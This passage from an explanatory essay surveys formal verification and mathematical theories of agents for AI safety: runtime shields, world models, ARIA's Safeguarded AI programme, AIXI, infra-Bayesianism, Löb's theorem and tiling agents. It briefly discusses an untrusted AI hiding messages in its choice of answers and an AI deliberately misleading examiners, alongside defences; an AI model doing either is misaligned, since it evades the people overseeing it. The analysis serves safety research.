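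Together the contracts imply that a room that starts below 25 degrees stays below 25 degrees. Although each part relies on the other, this can be proved by induction because the cooling unit's guarantee is always one minute ahead of its assumption. If both contracts were about the same moment, the argument would be circular and would fail. For example, a room at 40 degrees with servers producing 150 kilowatts satisfies both "if the load is low, the air is cool" and "if the air is cool, the load is low", because both conditions are false.

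Engineers cannot make the weather or a passer-by meet a contract's assumption, so they often add a second contract, with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee, for when the first assumption fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for self-driving cars. The car would obey all its rules in situations its designers had modelled, and a smaller set of core rules everywhere else.

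### Monitors and fallbacks

A system can also check its assumptions while it runs by using a runtime monitor, a program that compares what is happening with the environment model. A shield, like the judge that Melo and colleagues would put inside an AI system, checks each command before it takes effect and replaces dangerous ones with a safe fallback.

Suppose the delivery robot works on a loading dock with a sheer edge. From its top speed of 2 metres per second, it needs at most 1.2 metres to stop, including 0.2 metres before the brakes take effect. An AI that nobody understands steers it, sending a new command every half second. The shield passes on a command only if the robot is more than 2.2 metres from the edge, and otherwise applies the brakes. The robot travels at most 1 metre between checks, so at the next check it still has more than 1.2 metres left and can stop in time. (A better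 shield would let it creep closer at low speed.)

The proof assumes nothing about the AI, so it holds even if the AI tries to drive off the edge. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, describes a general version of this design. Engineers need to prove only that a simple backup controller could still recover from any state the clever controller might put the system in within the next step or two, not that the clever controller itself is safe.

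The proof assumes that the brakes work as described. On a wet floor the robot might slow only half as quickly, so it would need 2.2 metres to stop and could go over the edge. A monitor could measure the braking each time and lower the speed limit if the braking was weak. That works if the robot first meets a wet patch in the middle of the dock, but if the only wet patch is beside the edge, the monitor won't detect the problem until the robot is already going over.

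A safe fallback also has to exist, as it does for Melo and colleagues' filter. Dalrymple and colleagues want a moving car to have a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody has verified it again. Shorter periods make the proofs easier, but they help less with actions whose harm appears months later.

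### Sets of possible environments

An engineer who doesn't know an exact probability can work with a range. Suppose a hospital buys a medicine from two suppliers, each of which fails to deliver with a probability between 1% and 5%. The hospital runs out only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of running out is at most 0.25%. But if the engineer can't rule out that both suppliers buy from the same factory, the worst case is that they always fail together, and the proven bound rises to 5%, twenty times higher.

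Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and writing a proof that covers every behaviour in the set. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour both accurate and readable, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. A set can be much simpler because it only has to include whatever people actually do.

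If an over-approximation of the environment's possible behaviors is wide enough to include a pedestrian who runs into the road, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a car.

### Learning which theory is true

Data can narrow the set. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the paper, has proposed an AI that works out from data how probable different theories of the world are, then uses these probabilities to bound the risk of harm. Statisticians call a theory's probability before seeing the data its prior, and its probability afterwards its posterior.

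For example, suppose an AI agent asks to open a valve in a chemical plant, and three theories of the plant are under consideration:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that opening the valve causes a leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in a million |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 2 |

The average risk is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from theory C. A more cautious method uses the highest risk under any theory that is still credible. This requires choosing how improbable a theory must become before it no longer counts as credible.

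Probability theory guarantees that if a theory is true, the chance that its posterior ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%. Such a fall requires the theories' average prediction to give the data at least a hundred times the probability that the true theory gives them, which rarely happens when the true theory is generating the data. So if the theories started with equal priors of one-third, the engineer can ignore any theory whose posterior has fallen to 1 in 300 or less. Theory C is still above that threshold, so the bound is 1 in 2 and the valve stays shut. If further data cut C's posterior to 1 in 1,000, the engineer could ignore C, and the bound would fall to the 1 in 1,000 given by theory B.

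The bound depends on the true theory being on the list. Suppose the valve is harmless in warm weather and usually leaks in frost, and none of the three theories mentions frost. A summer of data would push theory A's posterior towards 100%, and the bound would fall to 1 in a million just before the first cold morning. Collecting more summer data would make this worse. (Some researchers are developing learning theory for agents whose environment isn't among their hypotheses.)

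A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but calculating the exact posterior soon becomes impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate it, and expect the approximation to approach the true posterior as the networks get larger or train for longer. But at any moment the network may still be wrong, and someone would have to estimate by how much.

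### A one-in-a-billion proof and a 1% doubt

Suppose engineers prove that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a billion per hour, the kind of figure that aviation regulators require for catastrophic failures. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the environment model is wrong in a way that matters, and let q be the chance of failure per hour if it is. The total chance of failure in an hour is then at most

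0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × q

| Chance of failure per hour if the model is wrong (q) | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2 in a billion |

In the first two rows, almost all the risk comes from the doubt about the model. Lowering the proven figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would not noticeably change the total risk, while halving the doubt to 0.5% would halve it. The proven figure is informative only if the system would be extremely reliable even with the wrong model.

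In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2012) argued that an AGI should fail less than once in 10⁶³ logical operations, so that it would add little to the natural risk of mass extinction. He concluded that only mathematics could provide such a guarantee, because the best physical measurements are accurate to only about one part in 10¹⁷. But a theorem about an AGI's effects would need a model of the physical world, and the chance that the model is wrong would be far greater than 10⁻⁶³.

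The risk from model error also depends on whether the model is wrong from the start or can go wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose chance of being wrong is at most ε at each of n steps. A system proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps. But if the model has a 1% chance of being wrong from the start and otherwise stays correct, model error adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk, however long the system runs.

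A commenter on Kornai's argument recalled a similar point that Yudkowsky had made about computer chips. Engineers can't make a single transistor extremely unlikely to fail, because a tree might fall on the house and destroy the laptop. Chips are still reliable because nearly all the risk comes from events like this, which destroy every transistor at once. So it may be wrong to demand a tiny failure rate per operation.

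The alternative to a proof is testing. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most r, the system must run without failing for long enough that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing the same. This takes about 3/r hours. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure.

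A million copies running at once could finish in 125 days. But any change to the software would require starting the test again, and the test conditions would have to match those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. They say we can conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of passing. With 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about one failure in 330,000 miles. They add that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the result might then no longer hold.

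A proof can change what engineers test, but they still need testing for evidence that the model is right. They can try the robot's brakes thousands of times a week on the worst floors they can find, which is much easier than waiting for the robot to approach the edge of a dock in every possible way. Even so, they would need about 3 billion trials to show directly that the brakes fall short less than once in a billion stops. In practice, they add safety margins and spare parts, and must judge whether the spares would fail at the same time.

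### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these methods in an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. Before a powerful AI's output can affect the world, a verifier checks whether it meets a safety specification in a model of the environment, which they call a world model. As with the robot on the dock, no one needs to understand how the AI itself works.

The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that bound that converges to the true value with more computation. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The environment model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, over-approximate the environment's behavior.

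They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Level | Environment model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, compared with scientists' own | Plain-language rules interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
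| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Hand-written formulas for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Formulas in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the requirement must hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
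| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because people only have to understand the proof checker. The highest level for the environment model is to have no model, much as the seL4 proof assumes nothing about what programs will do with their access. Designers can mix levels, for instance by using a strict model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

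Their examples range from translating a program into another language to stabilising the climate. Translation is close to what CompCert already does. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which nobody knows how to write as a formula. For a medical adviser, the environment model is a model of the human body. The examples show what an engineer would have to supply but don't show how to obtain it.

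They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably. If such an AI is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof has to cover everything that might happen. They also point out that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down lets other people challenge them. This is a better answer, although it supports explicit models more than it supports the word "guaranteed".

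### Does the difficulty just move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but its advocates overstate what it can do for AI. He argues that proving a system safe in a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

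He says that Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He mentions that biologists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does. This example raises a difficulty for over-approximation as well as for exact models, because people can't easily check that a model includes something they have never heard of.

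He also doubts that verified software could replace general AI. It would be worse at the tasks that machine learning does best, and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answers.

He was blunter in a later written exchange, calling it "risible" to claim that people could find sound over-approximations that weren't vacuous, or specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. He thought monitors were an excellent idea, but that they would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. He said he would love to see a demonstration project.

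Ammann had replied to this kind of criticism in early 2025. She largely agreed that nobody can verify the parameters of a large network, but said the proposal doesn't require this because the verifier checks the AI's outputs. She also argued that critics were asking for more precision than a proof needs. It is hopeless to predict how many times a particular person will cough after catching a virus, but to prove that a virus can't infect people, she says, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not approve a virus that could infect someone.

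This is a good example of an over-approximation that someone might use in practice, but the list of surface proteins would have to be complete, and the calculation would have to catch every dangerous pair. The test would also cover only infection, not other threats such as a gene for a poison. Ammann accepts that her wider plan for using such tests against biological threats is too hard for now, and expects AI to help build the models.

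She also proposed a defence against an untrusted AI that hides messages in its choice among several correct answers. The verifier would demand a proof that its answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information.

Ammann conceded much of what Hatfield-Dodds says about scope. She doesn't think the approach suits problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes, and hopes that many narrow applications would together protect society from more general AI. This narrower scope makes the proposal more believable but less ambitious than some of the examples in the paper. Another critic asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate people, and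 Ammann's reply to critics gives no method for doing so.

Hatfield-Dodds's remark about monitors seems hasty. The robot on the dock needs both a theorem about the model and a monitor that checks whether the model still applies. But his objection to the name has some merit. One researcher who works on the approach said that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is meant as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

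### What ARIA's programme has done

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build and demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, on problems such as balancing energy networks and planning clinical trials. The agency hoped that success would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers in place.

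In November 2025 ARIA announced a change of course, citing unexpectedly fast progress in frontier AI (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning and moved the money to general tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for larger projects on physical systems, though existing projects would continue. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

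The programme has mostly produced groundwork so far. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA was still building and testing its tools in mid-2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. It has not yet produced evidence that would settle the argument with Hatfield-Dodds, and it no longer focuses mainly on the physical systems where his doubts are greatest.

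The new focus is cybersecurity, where the environment is easier to describe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, concentrates on attacks that consist only of sending bits to a computer, and a proof can cover any sequence of bits. The call leaves out attacks that trick people, tamper with suppliers or exploit physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American defence programme that put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attempts to break in.

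In its call, ARIA funds attackers as well as provers because a proof's specification and assumptions may be wrong. ARIA scheduled the first projects to start in September 2026 and run in eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks while an independent team can watch all their work. The independent team then spends a week trying to break the component. The builders use the last week to study the attackers' report and choose their next target.

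## Which new mathematical theories of agents are being tried?

Guaranteed safe AI relies on an external verifier, so nobody needs to understand the AI itself. Some researchers instead want a theory of agents, with theorems about any agent that learns, plans or builds successors in a certain way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter began one such theory in 2000, when he defined an ideal agent called AIXI for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to collect as much as it can.

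### An ideal agent for every computable world

AIXI gives a prior weight to every environment that a computer program could simulate. The weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by the rules of probability, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run it, because calculating the weights exactly would require solving the halting problem.

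According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. This is false for some choices of the weights. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI can fail as a result.

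The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but it can determine how AIXI behaves. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the chosen language makes AIXI about 99% sure that it is in one particular world. As long as the agent sits still, that world behaves just as AIXI would expect from all the other worlds combined, and the reward averages 0.1 per step. If the agent ever moves, its reward is 0 from then on.

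Moving then has an expected value of at most about 0.01, even if every other world would give the maximum reward for it, so AIXI sits still. While it sits still, it sees nothing that could lower the 99%. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they proved that one exists for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions) that keeps getting more than some small amount of reward. For example, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

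Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, including one that never does anything. If two policies ever choose differently, then for each choice, some computable environment gives the maximum reward forever after that choice and no reward after the other. Neither policy therefore does at least as well as the other in every environment.

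Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more. As a result, in every computable environment, its average performance over time approaches the best still available to it. This guarantee is weak in environments with traps, because an agent that falls into one soon does as well as any agent could there. Leike and Hutter add that Lattimore's agent must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is a poor property in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

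AIXI's list also leaves out some worlds that matter. Since AIXI isn't computable, a world that contains a second AIXI generally isn't computable either. Real agents have a similar difficulty because they can't store a complete simulation of a world that contains their own computer and many others.

### When the true world isn't on the list

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents like the learner that had never considered frost, which became most confident about its valve just before the first cold morning. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced it in 2020. In an ordinary Bayesian theory, each hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might see. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of such probability assignments, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result across the set.

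Suppose that opening the valve earns 1 unit if nothing leaks and loses 100 units if something does, while leaving it shut earns nothing. Under one possible hypothesis, the chance of a leak is one in a million in warm weather and could be anything in frost. On a warm day the agent opens the valve, for an expected gain of 0.9999 units. On a frosty day the worst case is a certain leak, so the agent keeps the valve shut. If the hypothesis is true and the year has 200 warm days, the agent can expect to earn almost 200 units, however likely leaks are in frost.

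An agent doesn't know at the start which hypotheses are true, so the theorems are about its regret. This is roughly how much less reward it gets than it could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis to rely on. Researchers look for algorithms whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves such bounds for the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. It also proves lower bounds, which show how much regret is unavoidable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes settings in which the agent's actions change the state of its surroundings. One kind of model there has a single recommended action for each state. It predicts only that, if the agent takes that action, the reward plus some measure of the next state will average at least a certain amount. It makes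 no predictions about other actions, so it contains far less than the complete simulation AIXI would need.

The hypothesis still has to be true. "Anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing. The agent can treat frosty days separately only if some hypothesis includes the weather. Engineers face the same choice when they over-approximate an environment. Infra-Bayesianism improves on this by letting the agent learn which of many partial descriptions to rely on, instead of having an engineer pick one in advance.

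A bad choice at a slot machine also affects only that turn, but a mistake at a chemical plant may leave no chance to try again. The claim in the title of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is unsurprising, because an agent that plans for the worst case ought to do better in it. More informative results would show how much performance such agents lose in ordinary conditions, and whether anyone can run them on large problems.

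### Trusting a successor

Another group of researchers wants theorems about agents that build better agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to the simplest version of this idea.

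Suppose an AI acts only after finding a proof, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict what the successor will do, because the reason to build the successor is that it will find things the original can't. But the original knows that the successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.

To approve the successor, the AI must prove within T that, for every action the successor might take, if T proves the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves P, then P" only if T also proves P. So T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening the vault. A sound system can't prove that, so the AI can't approve its successor in this way.

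Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's result that no consistent system with basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Add the axiom "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can then prove that T doesn't prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "P is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so T proves P.

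The AI could give its successor a weaker proof system that T can prove sound. The successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds but thought these solved only part of the problem.

Löb's theorem causes trouble when an AI must itself prove that everything its successors later decide to do will be safe. A proof checker can still screen each new version of a system that rewrites itself, because each proof concerns only that version's own behaviour, and the people who built the checker, not the AI, assume that the theory T is sound.

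One critic of this research thought the problem came from not thinking concretely enough, because people seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour. That is a good reason to doubt that the problem would stop a capable AI from improving itself. But people make such predictions without proof, so their example doesn't help anyone who wants one.

Löb's theorem can also be used to prove that two programs will cooperate. Suppose the programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof in T that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves P, and the programs do cooperate. Researchers have extended the result to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. The result is a nontrivial theorem about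 how two agents behave together, but it requires each program to have the other's exact code.

More recent work studies agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. The agents in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own beliefs, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to that kind of reasoning. One of these agents picks a policy at the outset that covers every situation it might meet. *Understanding Trust* proves that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and so is worth just as much.

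Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at the outset never has to trust a later decision. They also say nobody could build a powerful agent that way. A more realistic agent decides each action as it comes, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it expects to earn more by pressing red again, even though pressing green both times would earn more.

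They prove a similar theorem for this agent, but only by assuming there are no such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try weaker assumptions about what the agent believes about its own later choices. A working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, finds that an error in those beliefs weakens the conclusion by the same amount, so the agent would have to learn to predict itself ever more accurately.

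Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the agent prefers to stay as it is, which may also be true of an agent with a harmful goal.

### Estimates in place of proofs

A proof about a trained network has to allow for the worst combination of its small leftover terms, even though in practice they probably mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI safe, wants a rigorous way to reason about what is probably true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start from mathematicians' existing habit of treating two quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason to think they are related.

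Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave an argument of this sort for Fermat's Last Theorem. A simplified version for fourth powers considers sums a⁴ + b⁴ in which the larger of a and b is m. There are m fourth powers among the numbers up to m⁴, so a number of about that size has roughly one chance in m³ of being a fourth power. If being a sum of two fourth powers doesn't change that chance, then the expected number of solutions among the roughly m such sums is about m/m³, or 1/m². For m = 1,000 that is one in a million, and for all larger values of m together it is about one in a thousand. So once a computer has checked the small cases, a solution is very unlikely.

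The same reasoning gives 1/m for cubes. Those fractions add up to infinity, so the estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, but mathematicians have known since the 18th century that there are none. The estimate ignores some structure that cubes have. A heuristic argument can therefore be wrong without containing any mistake, and a further argument can overturn it.

Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a collection of arguments and returns an estimate. It would reason about the quantity's structure instead of sampling, as a simulation does. They list conditions a good estimator should meet and show that one simple version is inadequate. Their main open problem was whether any estimator accepts the arguments that seem valid and rejects spurious ones. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this subject deductive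 estimation and notes that few earlier researchers had tried to write down the rules such arguments follow, although mathematicians use these arguments all the time.

In AI, an estimator would be most valuable for failures too rare to show up in tests. Its estimates can differ greatly from proven bounds. For the hospital with two medicine suppliers, the proven bound on the risk of running out was 5%, but the presumption of independence gives at most 0.25%.

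If both suppliers relied on the same factory, the estimate would not change until somebody noticed this and presented it as an argument. An attacker would look for the relations that nobody had noticed. Heuristic arguments could describe ordinary risks in large networks much better than worst-case proofs do, but they would not provide a guarantee.

### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide range of tasks, its choices reveal how its environment works. The proof doesn't assume any particular design for the agent.

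Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent doesn't act at random, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

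If n is more than 1 and δ is less than 1, then someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate P̂ for every P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose a robot arm picks up a box with probability 0.7 at each attempt, and we want to infer that probability from the robot's choices. We give the robot the goal of either pressing a red button and then succeeding at most r times in 100 attempts, or pressing a green button and then succeeding more than r times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

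A perfect agent aims for the more likely outcome. It presses green if r is 50, because more than 50 successes is almost certain, and red if r is 90. If we raise r one step at a time, the agent switches from green to red at 70, so the probability must be about 70/100.

An imperfect agent may pick the less likely outcome when the two are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less exact. But the number of successes will usually be between 61 and 79, so if r is far outside that range, an agent that chose wrongly would nearly always fail. As the number of attempts n grows, the range narrows as a share of n, and the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other because the robot must be able to get back to the box after every attempt.

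Suppose n is 101 and δ is 0.1. For a transition with probability 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. For a transition with probability one in a million, the error is at most about 0.00015, which is 150 times the probability itself. So a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events, and safety proofs often depend on those events. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step.

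The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The theorem gave no guarantee for these agents, because they failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below one half. For agents that never act at random, Cifuentes gets an error that shrinks faster, using simpler goals that each offer a choice between only two sequences.

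Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the whole state applies even to an agent that sees nothing. The goals refer to hidden states, so such an agent can reach a goal without finding out. It has unlimited time, so after pressing the button it can act at random until it has made all its attempts. He warns that the result might become false if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its surroundings.

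Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable agents to help make those agents safe. This could give verifiers the environment model they need. The theorem also strengthens the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that if an AI can make complicated plans that work reliably, accurate models must be possible too. But it supports that argument only for an agent that is good at a wide range of goals, not for an attacker with a single plan that works.

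An examiner would also have to know that the agent is as competent as the theorem assumes. An AI could press the wrong buttons to mislead its examiners, and the theorem would then no longer apply to it. The examiner needs a complete list of the environment's states as well, in order to state the goals in terms of them. Nobody has such a list for an open environment.

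## Would a better theory give guarantees or prove them impossible?

If Goertzel is right that a highly intelligent system on realistic hardware must be somewhat unpredictable, a better theory may mostly show which guarantees are impossible. He designed a self-improving AGI called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) with proofs in mind, but he expected designs of that kind to need far too much computing power.

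GOLEM wraps around another AI system and searches for better versions of its program. It estimates how well each candidate would achieve its goals and installs the most promising one, while the parts that test and judge the candidates can stay fixed. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sketches an argument that GOLEM may be "steadfast", meaning that it would keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. It concedes that proving a useful rate of improvement may be hard, which matters because a system that never changes would also keep its goals. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) considers a version that can also update its goals, and says that how those goals would evolve is not at all well understood. Goertzel guesses that they would drift towards compassion.

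His conjecture about unpredictability could be true without ruling out proofs. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one item, putting the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorting each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, a million-item list that is already in order takes about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks at random, any list of a million different items takes about 25 million on average. Nobody can predict which comparisons the random version will make, but a short induction proves that the list always comes out sorted.

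Goertzel would need to show that an AGI's unpredictability extends to the behaviour people want to constrain. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, find the same gap in a published argument that people cannot consistently predict a superhuman AI's exact actions. The argument doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are still precise enough to be useful.

### Two doors

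A much firmer obstacle doesn't depend on computing power. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. In one possible world the left door is fatal, and in the other the right door is, but the worlds look identical until the agent has chosen. The agent therefore chooses the left door with the same probability, p, in both worlds. It survives with probability 1 − p in the first and p in the second, and these can't both be more than one half.

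Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) gives a version of this argument in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward. No future theory can guarantee that an agent will survive in every possible environment, because the two-door argument already proves that no agent will.

The argument assumes that the agent has no clue, that it can't wait, and that the mistake is permanent. Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows how much the last assumption matters. In general, no universal agent can learn to do as well as one that knew its environment from the start. But a variant of AIXI can do so in certain ergodic environments, where an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

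Lattimore's exploring agent has the more modest aim of eventually doing as well as it still can in every computable environment. Even this aim is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent certain to achieve it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to get itself destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no way of coming to harm would have lost most of its ability to act.

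Suppose the agent keeps passing a red button but stops pressing it after the tenth press. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh press and then gives the maximum reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out, and an agent in it that never pressed again would miss the reward. So to be sure of doing well in every computable environment, the agent must press the button again and again, and do the same with any other action it keeps having the chance to take. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 presses is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

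(The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward for ever. An agent that had found one could stop exploring.)

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out. He was right not to try, so the standard of optimality is at fault. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring once it estimates that further experiments aren't worth the risk.

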